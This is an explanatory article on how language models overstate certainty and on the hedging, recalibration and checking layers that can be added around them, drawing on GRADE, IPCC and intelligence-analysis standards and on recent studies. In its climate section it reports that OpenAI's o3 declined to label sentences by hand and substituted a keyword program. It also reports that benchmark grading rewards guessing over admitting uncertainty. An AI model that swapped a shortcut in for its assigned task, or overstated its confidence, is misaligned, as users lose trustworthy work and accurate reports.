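# Correcting overstated certainty in language models with added hedging and checking layers

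## What does it mean for a model to overstate certainty, and what can be added around it?

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, overstates certainty when it words a claim more firmly than the evidence supports. In a research summary for a health ministry, for example, a model might write that waiving surgical fees "increases" the uptake of cataract surgery when the evidence only supports "may increase". The example comes from *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019), which took it from a systematic review, a study that gathers and weighs the research on one question. The reviewers found that uptake nearly doubled when fees were waived (a risk ratio of 1.94), but the plausible range ran from a 14% rise to more than a tripling, and the studies matched the question only indirectly. They therefore rated the certainty of the evidence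 as low, which is why the sentence needs "may".

An organisation that buys access to a model usually cannot retrain it to write this way, but it can add layers around it. The *underlying model* is the model as supplied. A *layer*, or wrapper, is any instruction, program or further model call added around the underlying model without changing its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Many layers work by adding *hedges*, words such as "probably" or "limited evidence suggests" that lower the stated certainty of a claim. Whether a layer has worked depends on what "too firm" means, and the three standards for judging this can give different results for the same sentence.

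### Calibration, faithfulness and evidence fit

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model states 90% confidence in each of a hundred claims and ninety are right, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration can only be judged over many claims, because the outcome of a single claim can't show that the 90% estimate was wrong.

Faithfulness compares the wording with the model's own uncertainty. Ask a model the same question twenty times and it may contradict its first answer in eight of them, while wording every answer as plain fact. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this mismatch into a score. Each assertion receives two numbers between 0 and 1. Its decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. Its confidence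 is 1 minus the share of repeated answers that contradict it. Then, averaging over all the assertions in a response:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

In the example, the confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. Unhedged wording has a decisiveness of 1, so the answer scores 0.6. If the model had written "probably" and readers took that to mean about 65%, the score would be 0.95. Hedging a claim that the model never contradicts lowers the score just as much as failing to hedge an uncertain one.

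A plain average of these scores overrates a model that is usually consistent, because unhedged wording suits most of its answers. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted answers into ten bands of confidence and gave each band equal weight. On this corrected average, a model that never hedges gets about 0.5, and so does one that hedges at random. A score of 1 means perfect faithfulness. According to *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), 0 would mean that the wording is exactly reversed, firmest where the model is least sure. A second language model judged both wording and contradictions. On 100 examples, its confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores from the researchers' labels.

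Later work, such as *MetaFaith* (2025), has largely kept the formula. Its weak point is the estimate of what the model "believes". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that write out long working before they answer, and found that different confidence estimators gave divergent results for the same working. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which estimator produced it. The study also found that faithfulness held steady while accuracy varied, which is a good reason to treat faithfulness and calibration separately.

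*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that faithfulness is the attainable goal, even though readers want the truth. Faithfulness depends only on the model's internal state, whereas calibration to the truth depends on knowing when that state is mistaken. The paper accepts that a perfectly faithful model can still be wrong, for example when it gives the same wrong answer twenty times and states it without hedging. It calls such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge will remove.

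Evidence fit, the last of the three, compares the firmness of the wording with the strength of the evidence as experts in the field grade it. The cataract sentence shows that it can give a different result from the other two. Suppose that waiving fees really does raise uptake, and that the model gives this answer in all twenty samples. The flat version is then faithful, and because it is right, it also passes on calibration if nearly all of the model's other flat claims are right. But it fails on evidence fit, because a few indirect and imprecise studies do not support an unqualified "increases". The hedged version, with "may", fits the evidence but is unfaithful, because the model gave the same answer in every sample.

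A layer therefore cannot always satisfy all three. In professions that grade their evidence, readers take the wording to describe the strength of that evidence. Evidence fit matters more to them, and they have little use for wording that reflects how consistently a model repeats its answer. Calibration matters more in forecasting, where predictions can be checked against outcomes.

### Putting numbers on it

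The usual summary of calibration is *expected calibration error*. Group the claims by stated confidence. In each group take the gap between the average stated confidence and the share of claims that proved right, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of all the claims:

ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |stated confidence − share right|

Suppose a model makes 100 claims with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then makes another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 58 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.02. Each group holds half of the claims, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11, where zero would be perfect.

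Almost all of the 0.11 comes from the firmly stated claims, which readers are most likely to act on, but the single figure doesn't show this. It also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, since a model that states 70% and is right 90% of the time has the same gap as one that states 90% and is right 70% of the time. The measured error also depends on how the claims are grouped. If 80 of the claims stated at 60% had been right, the two groups would each be off by 0.20, in opposite directions. Pooling them would give an average stated confidence of 75% and a share right of 75%, so the measured error would be zero.

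Counting only right answers would be worse, because it directly rewards overstatement. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) imagined an analyst who in spring 2012 thinks it 60% likely that Bashar al-Assad will stay in power through the year. If she is scored on her share of correct predictions, she can predict flatly that he will stay and expect 0.6 points. If she instead reports 60% and 40%, and earns the probability she gave to whichever outcome happens, she expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, so stating her real view lowers her expected score. Something similar may happen with language models, since their training favours answering over holding back, according to Yona and colleagues (2026).

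A confidence score can have low calibration error and still not be useful. If a model is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every claim, its expected calibration error is zero, but a reader with time to check ten claims out of a hundred can't use the scores to choose which ten. A useful score also needs *discrimination*, the ability to rank right claims above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, while guessing or a constant 60% gives 0.5. The model with 200 claims does little better, at about 0.57, because its firm claims are right only somewhat more often than its cautious ones.

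*Blanket hedging* softens every claim equally, which is like giving every claim 60% confidence. It can make a document's average confidence match its average accuracy, but it removes the difference between strong and weak claims.

Real confidence scores fall between these extremes. In their 2026 review of published results on factual questions, Yona and colleagues found AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers means also withholding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, that share is still about 28%. These figures come mostly from short questions with one correct answer. Analytic prose is unlikely to be easier, since a paragraph may hold a dozen claims of different kinds.

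### The scales professionals already use

Several professions have long-established conventions for how certain a statement may sound, and a layer that adds hedges has to use the terms its readers know.

In medicine, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) sorts evidence into four levels of certainty. Reviewers lower the level for risk of bias, imprecise estimates, inconsistent results, indirect evidence or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. A template by Santesso and colleagues matches wording to each level. With high certainty, a treatment "reduces" the outcome; with moderate certainty, it "probably" or "likely" reduces it; with low certainty, it "may" reduce it, or "the evidence suggests" that it does; with very low certainty, "the evidence is very uncertain". The size of the effect is worded separately ("slightly", "a large reduction"),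 so a sentence can report both a large effect and weak evidence.

The choice of words was partly a compromise. Santesso and colleagues surveyed producers and users of reviews, and 57% rejected "suggests" for low-certainty evidence. The team had planned to revise any phrase that at least 40% rejected, but they kept "suggests" in the template. They removed "appears" after some respondents objected that it sounded supernatural.

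*Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* (Pacheco, Rêgo and colleagues, 2026) brought together 102 systematic reviews and found no high-certainty evidence for any of the conditions assessed. It found low- to moderate-certainty evidence of benefit for chronic non-cancer pain and a handful of other conditions. A model that summarises this literature and writes, without qualification, that cannabis medicines "reduce" chronic pain overstates the certainty of the evidence, even if the medicines do reduce it.

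*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's assessments. *Confidence* has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors judge it from the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among its strands (low, medium or high), and must not interpret it as a probability. *Likelihood* is a probability, with a fixed range for each term. For events, the guidance mostly reserves likelihood terms for findings that already have high confidence, and it forbids using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. It also lets authors state overwhelmingly supported findings as fact, so a layer that hedged those findings would make the text worse.

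US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It also has probability terms, but with different ranges.

| Term (IPCC / ICD 203) | IPCC likelihood | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
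| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. In a GRADE sentence, "likely" signals moderate-certainty evidence and doesn't correspond to a percentage. An instruction to "use calibrated language" doesn't specify which of these meanings the model's reader will assume.

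Directive 203 also has analysts state their confidence in the basis for a judgement. Confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse, and ODNI forbids putting both in the same sentence. NIU (2024), a US National Intelligence University paper completed around 2019 and released in 2024 under freedom-of-information law, gives two invented examples. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will, because a poor basis for judgement cannot support a probability near 99%. The paper traces the confusion to the 2007 version of the directive, which never defined confidence levels, and reports that the 2015 revision did not end it. Where human experts disagree about what a label means, an added layer has no fixed standard for applying it.

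Calibration tests suit likelihood terms, because the events they describe eventually happen or don't. GRADE wording and confidence levels need tests of whether they match the evidence.

### One query through the layers

Suppose the ministry's question, whether waiving fees increases cataract surgery, passes through every common kind of layer in turn, though real systems often use one or two.

The first layer is an **instruction**, added to the question before the model sees it. It might ask the model to hedge where it is unsure, or provide the GRADE template and ask the model to choose its verb accordingly. This layer only requires being able to send text to the model and read its output. For example, the model might answer that waiving fees "increases" uptake.

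A **confidence estimate** then puts a number on that claim, and the requirements vary most at this step. The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, which yields *verbalised confidence* and again needs only text. Another is to ask the question many times and count contradictions among the answers. This works through any interface that allows repeated calls, but it can take many calls. The procedure of Yona and colleagues, which uses twenty extra answers and a judge to read and compare them, needs about sixty calls for one short answer if each step takes its own call. Other methods use token probabilities, the chances that the model gave to each word or word fragment it wrote, which are available only if the supplier exposes them. The most demanding methods read internal activations, the numbers passing through the network, so whoever uses them must run the model or have its operator's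 help. Suppose the ministry asks the model how sure it is, and the model replies 90%.

**Recalibration** replaces the stated confidence with a corrected figure, using a formula fitted to past claims with known answers. If claims stated at 90% have been right 70% of the time, the 90% becomes 70%. It requires a record of those past claims but no further access to the model.

With **deferral**, a program passes the case to a human if the corrected score is below a threshold. This requires no input beyond the score, but the ministry needs someone competent to take the case. If the threshold is 60%, this answer goes through without human review.

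**Rewriting** changes the wording to suit the score. A further model call can do this with text alone, and ordinary software can do it for a fixed template. GRADEpro, a program for review authors, generates an editable sentence from the effect size and certainty level that a reviewer enters. In the ministry's pipeline, the rewriter has only the 70%, so it writes that waiving fees "probably increases" uptake. That wording would be acceptable in an intelligence judgement, but a reader of medical reviews would take it to mean moderate-certainty evidence, which is one level too high. The rewriter could not have detected this from the score, because a chance of being right does not indicate the grade of the evidence.

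The last layer is **checking**, in which a second model call or a program tests the draft, here against the systematic review. It finds the low rating and changes "probably" to "may". A checker needs access to the text and, for this kind of error, to the source documents. Without the review, it could check only whether the sentence sounds overconfident, and "probably increases" does not sound overconfident. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) arrives at a similar requirement for intelligence analysis. A tool that drafts analysis must cite its documents and separate what they contain from its own characterisation, so that the analyst can verify both.

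## How far do current models overstate certainty in professional work?

How useful any of these layers is depends on how much the model overstates or understates certainty without them. Climate science is a good field for measuring this because IPCC authors state a confidence level after many of their findings. Researchers can remove the confidence level, ask a model to restore it, and compare the model's choice with the experts'.

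### Guessing the experts' confidence in climate findings

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 sentences labelled by confidence level from the three main volumes of the IPCC's sixth assessment. They used four levels, from "low" to "very high", because "very low confidence" hardly ever appears in the published reports. In June 2023 they tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL could identify the levels of 300 of these sentences. Random guessing would get 25% right. GPT-4 got 44.3%, or 47.0% when the prompt included four labelled examples, and three people without climate expertise got 36.3%. The models saw the findings without the supporting evidence, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

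To see which way the errors ran, the researchers scored the levels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high). GPT-4, with examples, was on average only 0.08 of a level too high, which looks like almost no overstatement. But its ratings barely followed the experts'. When the experts' rating rose by a full level, GPT-4's average rating rose by about a third of a level. If the four levels count equally, those two published figures imply roughly these ratings:

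| IPCC authors' level | Their score | GPT-4's average rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.1 | +1.1 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| High | 2 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Very high | 3 | 2.1 | −0.9 |

All three models overrated the certainty of low- and medium-confidence findings. Command-XL overrated findings overall, by an average of about 0.7 of a confidence level. GPT-4 underrated the strong findings, which nearly cancelled out its overrating of the weak ones.

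The errors also depended on which volume a sentence came from. Without examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated findings from the first volume too high on average and findings from the two later volumes slightly too low. The later volumes came out after GPT-3.5's training data ended. Both models also followed the experts about twice as closely on the first volume, so part of their success there may come from having memorized the published text. Lacombe and colleagues add that the volumes cover different subjects, which could explain some of the gap.

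Newer models did little better two years later. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested newer systems on the same 300 sentences, including reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without web search, at 48.7%. It labelled only five more sentences correctly than GPT-4 did in 2023, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the models still tended to overstate certainty. A much smaller language model that the researchers trained on the other ClimateX sentences scored 53.7%.

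OpenAI's o3 declined to label all 300 sentences by hand and eventually wrote a short program that looked for certain words. The program chose "high" for sentences containing "very likely", for example, and "medium" for those containing "suggest". It used no knowledge of climate science but scored 40.7%, better than the human non-experts. Some of the models' accuracy may therefore come from hedges already in the IPCC sentences, which a model doesn't have when it drafts its own text.

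The researchers also varied how much working Gemini 2.5 Flash could write before answering. With none, it got 41.7% right. Accuracy rose to 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens (words or word fragments) of working, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and was back to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model's average confidence was 6% too high with no working and 21.3% too high at 384 tokens. On a second set of questions, about how firmly the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified various substances and exposures as causes of cancer, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6%. The researchers conclude that longer reasoning harms calibration in general, but they varied the amount of working for only one model. The result is still a reason not to assume that a "think harder" setting will make wording more cautious.

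With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that models mainly lack access to evidence. However, the IPCC reports are online with the confidence labels printed in them, so the model may have found the original sentence and copied its label. It could not do that for a new finding.

A fairer test gives the model the evidence and hides the label. Lu (2025), in *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, extracted 612 conclusions from the same IPCC assessment, each with its supporting passage, and asked models to label them "low", "medium" or "high". DeepSeek-R1 got 66% right, OpenAI's o3-mini 65% and GPT-4o 58%. Without the passage, the scores fell to 57%, 58% and 41%. However, "high" was the correct answer for about 55% of the conclusions, so always answering "high" would come within 11 points of the best model. The passages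 were also easier to use than raw studies, because climate experts had already summarised and interpreted the research. Even with these passages, the models misjudged the strength of evidence for at least a third of the conclusions, though the accuracy figures don't show whether those errors were overstatements.

### Words for probabilities and ranges for quantities

Choosing a climate label requires judging evidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested the simpler skill of putting a known number into words. The study gave nine models lists of 100 simulated risk estimates, like those a separate prediction program might produce. For each list, the model had to pick one of the seven IPCC likelihood terms for the event and one of seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", for how firm the estimate was. The study varied the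 risk from 5% to 95%, the spread of the estimates and the setting, which ranged from floods and cancer to restaurant tips.

The study's main score, called calibration, measures something closer to discrimination. It rises when a model uses stronger terms for higher numbers and falls when a model leaves some terms unused. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and the next best model, Qwen3 32B, scored 0.78. The researchers also compared each chosen term with published probability ranges. All nine models picked terms that were too high on average, but GPT-5.4 was off by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its typical error, regardless of direction, was 0.08, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for the other models, most of which were small.

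A model can overstate a probability without overstating certainty. If it describes a 70% risk as "very likely", it does both, because the phrase implies too much confidence that the event will happen. Describing a 5% risk as "about as likely as not" also overstates the probability, but it understates certainty, because a 5% risk justifies much more confidence that the event won't happen.

The models did worse at describing how firm an estimate was. They used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether the estimates were close together or further apart. No model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Supplying the summary statistics directly did not improve the scores, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic. The test was partly unfair, because even the most spread-out lists of estimates mostly stayed within about 14 percentage points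 of the centre. This gave a model little reason to write "completely uncertain", but it lost marks for never using the phrase. With a different measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

Analysts also have to give ranges for quantities. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a benchmark of rough-estimate questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and the model gives a range for the exponent at a set level of confidence. On 500 test questions, ranges given at 99% confidence contained the true value about 65% of the time. The models tested were small commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all available by 2025, and larger or newer models may do better.

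Asking GPT-4o mini for more confidence made almost no difference to how often its ranges held the true value. They did so 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% when it asked for 95%, and 64% when it asked for 99%. A reader therefore learns no more from a "99% interval" in such a model's output than from a "90% interval".

Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that a model has, in effect, a full distribution of plausible answers, but bases each reply on a random part of it and treats that part as the whole. They call this the perception tunnel. If the part holds 65% of the probability, a range meant to cover 99% of it covers only 0.99 × 65%, or about 64%, of the full distribution. The same calculation gives about 62% for a 95% range and 59% for a 90% range. GPT-4o mini's figures are close to these, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model gives ranges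 of about the same width whatever confidence level the prompt asks for. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between the width of a model's range and the confidence level in the prompt, which fits the simpler explanation at least as well as the perception tunnel.

A model's probabilities may reflect more uncertainty than its written answers do. Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the probabilities GPT-4o mini gave to different answers, instead of asking it for a range, and these ranges contained the true value between 85% and 90% of the time.

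### Why models overstate

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. This later training seems to cause much of the miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare six openly available models before and after assistant training. It measured confidence as the probability a model gave to each answer option. On average, the assistant training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error by 0.13. For Qwen3 4B, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.24. Formatting the question as a chat added about another 0.03 on average.

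Preference training is the most commonly suspected cause of overstated certainty. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that sound sure, the assistant learns to sound sure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research in which reward models scored confident answers higher, whether or not the answers were right. Their own comparison covers all of the assistant training at once, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from preference training.

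Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model would do better to abstain. Under the usual grading, a model that guesses outranks an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, and a developer who tunes for the leaderboard will end up with the one that guesses.

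DeepSeek-V3 clearly failed the faithfulness standard in a small example from the paper. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Some errors would remain under any grading scheme. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has learned to predict that text can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because it has no pattern to work them out from. Their point about grading concerns the model's incentive to name a date when it could say that it doesn't know, and it doesn't measure how far grading has changed any particular model. Benchmarks that try to reward caution may not go far enough either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies WildBench, which scores replies to real users' questions out of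 ten, as the only one to give partial credit for uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" appears to score lower under the guidelines than a fair answer with minor fabrications.

The third explanation is that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by showing models a question with one of its possible answers and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. They changed only whether the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. On MMLU, the six models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The effect also appeared on maths problems and on questions without answer options, though for some models it was close to zero.

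The researchers repeated this for all four options of each question. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence levels should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own replies, the average totals ran from 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they appeared as the user's answers, the totals ran from 135% to 243%. Flattery can't explain why the totals were higher for the model's own replies, because it would raise the model's confidence in the user's answers instead.

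Models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears as their own earlier reply than when it appears in the user's message. GPT-5.2 showed this bias too, with confidence 11 points higher for its own answers when it gave a percentage and 22 points higher when it chose a phrase. The bias matters for layers that rely on a model's stated confidence, because asking for that confidence in the same conversation leaves the answer in the position that inflates it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose moving the answer into the user's message.

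The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 results suggest that progress has been uneven. GPT-5.4 could turn a given probability into a fitting phrase almost perfectly, but GPT-5.2, released shortly before it, still overstated its confidence in its own answers. A model can therefore be good at putting a given probability into words but poor at estimating how likely its own answers are to be right. Both results date from 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

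### Where models hedge too much

Language models are often criticized for overconfidence, but also for filling their prose with empty qualifications. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) found evidence for the second criticism. It compared 225 argumentative essays: 75 by human experts, 75 by human non-experts and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the human essays predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

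Bakhshi separates two kinds of hedge. A genuine one ties the claim to evidence or limits it, as in "some studies suggest that sleep loss may impair memory". "Performed hesitancy" only sounds uncertain, for example when a writer remarks that an issue is complex without saying what is in doubt. Per hundred sentences, the essays contained:

| Writer | Genuine markers | Performed markers | Performed share |
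|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28 | 6 | 17% |
| Human non-experts | 18 | 6 | 24% |
| Language models | 24 | 11 | 32% |

Overall, the models used about as many markers as the experts (roughly 36 and 34 per hundred sentences), but nearly a third of the models' markers gave no information about the evidence, compared with a sixth of the experts'. The models also left the argument open at the end of 24% of their essays, with a phrase such as "remains an open question", compared with about 3% for the experts. The four models did not differ significantly on the study's main measures.

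The study has three weaknesses. A language model counted the markers, and Bakhshi did not systematically check its counts against those of human readers. The prompt told the models to take a clear position and "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may have changed how much they hedged. Bakhshi thinks it made them use more genuine markers and fewer performed ones, but an instruction to discuss uncertainty could just as well produce more of both. The essays were about philosophy, culture and technology policy, so the result may not apply to a medical summary or an intelligence report.

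Even so, the finding is compatible with the evidence of overstatement. A model can write that "the picture is complex" in one sentence and state a weakly supported claim as fact in the next. A program that counts hedges would pass this text, and a layer that prompts the model to "express more uncertainty" could easily add more remarks about complexity without correcting the overstated claim.

The climate results show a different kind of excess caution. In the reconstructed ratings, GPT-4 rated findings that IPCC authors held with very high confidence almost a full level too low. In forecasting, the same bunching towards the middle would appear as probabilities too close to 50%. Suppose a system gives 65% to events that happen 85% of the time, and 35% to events that happen 15% of the time. It separates likely events from unlikely ones but is underconfident by 20 points at both ends. A layer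 that pulled its probabilities further towards 50% would make all of them less accurate.

Suppose a cautious layer lowered each of GPT-4's climate ratings in the reconstruction by one level. Low-confidence findings, which were rated 1.1 levels too high, would be almost right. But medium ones would go from 0.4 too high to 0.6 too low, high ones would end up 1.3 too low, and very high ones 1.9 too low. The average size of the error would grow from about 0.7 of a level to about 1.0. A climate ministry using this layer would see far fewer overstated findings, but it would also read that some of the best-established results in the field have only medium confidence.

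## Can instructions alone make a model hedge well?

An instruction is the easiest layer to add, because it needs no extra model calls and no record of past answers. An operator can put it in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before every conversation, or add it to each question. Two studies of scientific and medical text suggest that the result depends heavily on the content of the instruction. One instruction removed most of the overstated wording from a model's clinical advice, but an instruction to be accurate made research summaries overgeneralise more often.

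### Asking for wording that fits the evidence

*Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on all 59 statements from four European guidelines on bowel cancer surveillance, inherited risk and polyp removal. Each statement has two GRADE ratings, one for the strength of the recommendation and one for the quality of the evidence behind it. The researchers wrote a short invented case for each statement and, in December 2025, asked the model for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three specialists then judged, yes or no, whether the content of each answer matched the guideline and whether its wording matched the ratings. An answer failed on wording if, for example, it used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation. This second measure tests evidence fit, though the study calls it calibration.

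The content matched the guideline in 54 of the 59 answers (91.5%), but the wording fitted the ratings in only 44 (74.6%). Most of the failures came where the guideline panels had been cautious. The wording fitted 86.4% of the strong recommendations and 33.3% of the weak ones. It fitted 90.2% of the statements with high- or moderate-quality evidence and 44.4% of those with low-quality evidence. (The published counts behind these percentages add up to 43 and 45 instead of 44, which is too small a slip to change the pattern.)

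The researchers then resubmitted every case with a longer prompt, which included instructions to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to "calibrate the wording of your response accordingly". The wording now fitted in 56 answers (94.9%), and the content matched in 57. The improvement in wording was unlikely to be due to chance, according to a paired statistical test.

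Blanket hedging doesn't explain the gain either. Of the 59 recommendations, 44 were strong, and only three answers still failed, so at least 41 answers about strong recommendations were suitably worded. The raters seem to have penalised excess caution. With the plain prompt, they failed three answers about strong recommendations with good evidence, where the wording could hardly have been too firm.

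The study has several weaknesses. GPT-5.2 answered each case only once per prompt, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. All three raters had co-written the paper, and one had also helped write the cases. They knew the graded strength of each statement, which they needed for the comparison, but they could probably also tell which prompt had produced an answer if it discussed the quality of its evidence. The raters agreed almost perfectly, but this could be because they shared the same expectations.

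Yes/no scoring also doesn't measure how far the wording missed, and it combines the strength of a recommendation and the quality of its evidence into one mark, though the two can differ. The study's counts imply that ten statements were strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence. For these, "should" fits the recommendation but may overstate the evidence, and a single mark can't show which of the two the answer got right.

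### Asking for accuracy

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. It counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied a result to a whole category of people or things, moved it from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and did not mention the doses or the 26 weeks.

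For the abstracts, the researchers tried three prompts: a simple request for a summary, one that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one that told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Overall, the step-by-step prompt made no significant difference. The accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.26. The rate rises by less than the odds. For example, if a model generalises in 46% of its summaries, an odds ratio of 1.90 would raise that to about 62%.

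The effect varied widely between models. The table shows how often summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained generalised conclusions. Only 20 of the original abstracts contained such conclusions.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

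Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralization but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Peters and Chin-Yee tested only one wording of the accuracy request, so another wording might not have increased overgeneralization.

Their measure is also about how broad a claim is, which is not quite the same as how certain it sounds. Many of the summaries counted as generalised contained hedges such as "may" or "suggests". GRADE's template uses the present tense, so the sentence that waiving fees "may increase" cataract surgery could count as a generalisation if the original reported its result in the past tense. The accuracy prompt made claims broader, but the study doesn't show that it made them sound more certain.

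### A scale or a virtue?

The two prompts may have had opposite results because only the guideline prompt referred to an external scale. Every guideline statement has a published strength and evidence rating, and the prompt instructed the model to match its wording to those ratings. The instruction in the accuracy prompt was "Do not introduce any inaccuracies." A summary that says a drug "is effective" does not look inaccurate if the trial found that it worked, so a model could follow that instruction and still drop the details that limited the finding.

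This is a hypothesis, because neither study tried both kinds of instruction on the same model and texts. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and scoring. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest another explanation, which they haven't tested either. People who try not to think of something often think of it more, and mentioning inaccuracies may have had a similar effect on the models.

Some evidence suggests that naming a confidence scale in the prompt is not enough to make a model hedge well. In the climate tests by Lacombe and colleagues, the prompt named the IPCC's confidence levels, yet even the best general-purpose model was wrong more than half the time until it could search the web, where the labels are published. Maida and colleagues used ChatGPT's standard web interface, which can also search, but they don't report whether GPT-5.2 did so. The longer prompt may have helped by leading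 the model to look up or recall published ratings.

### Telling a model that it can judge its own confidence

*MetaFaith* tested whether instructions improve faithfulness, the match between a model's wording and its own uncertainty. It first tried simple requests, such as telling the model that if it was unsure it should "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer". With no such request, 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 on the corrected faithfulness score, where a model that never hedges gets about 0.5. With the best of four simple requests for each set of questions, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. No single wording was best for all the models.

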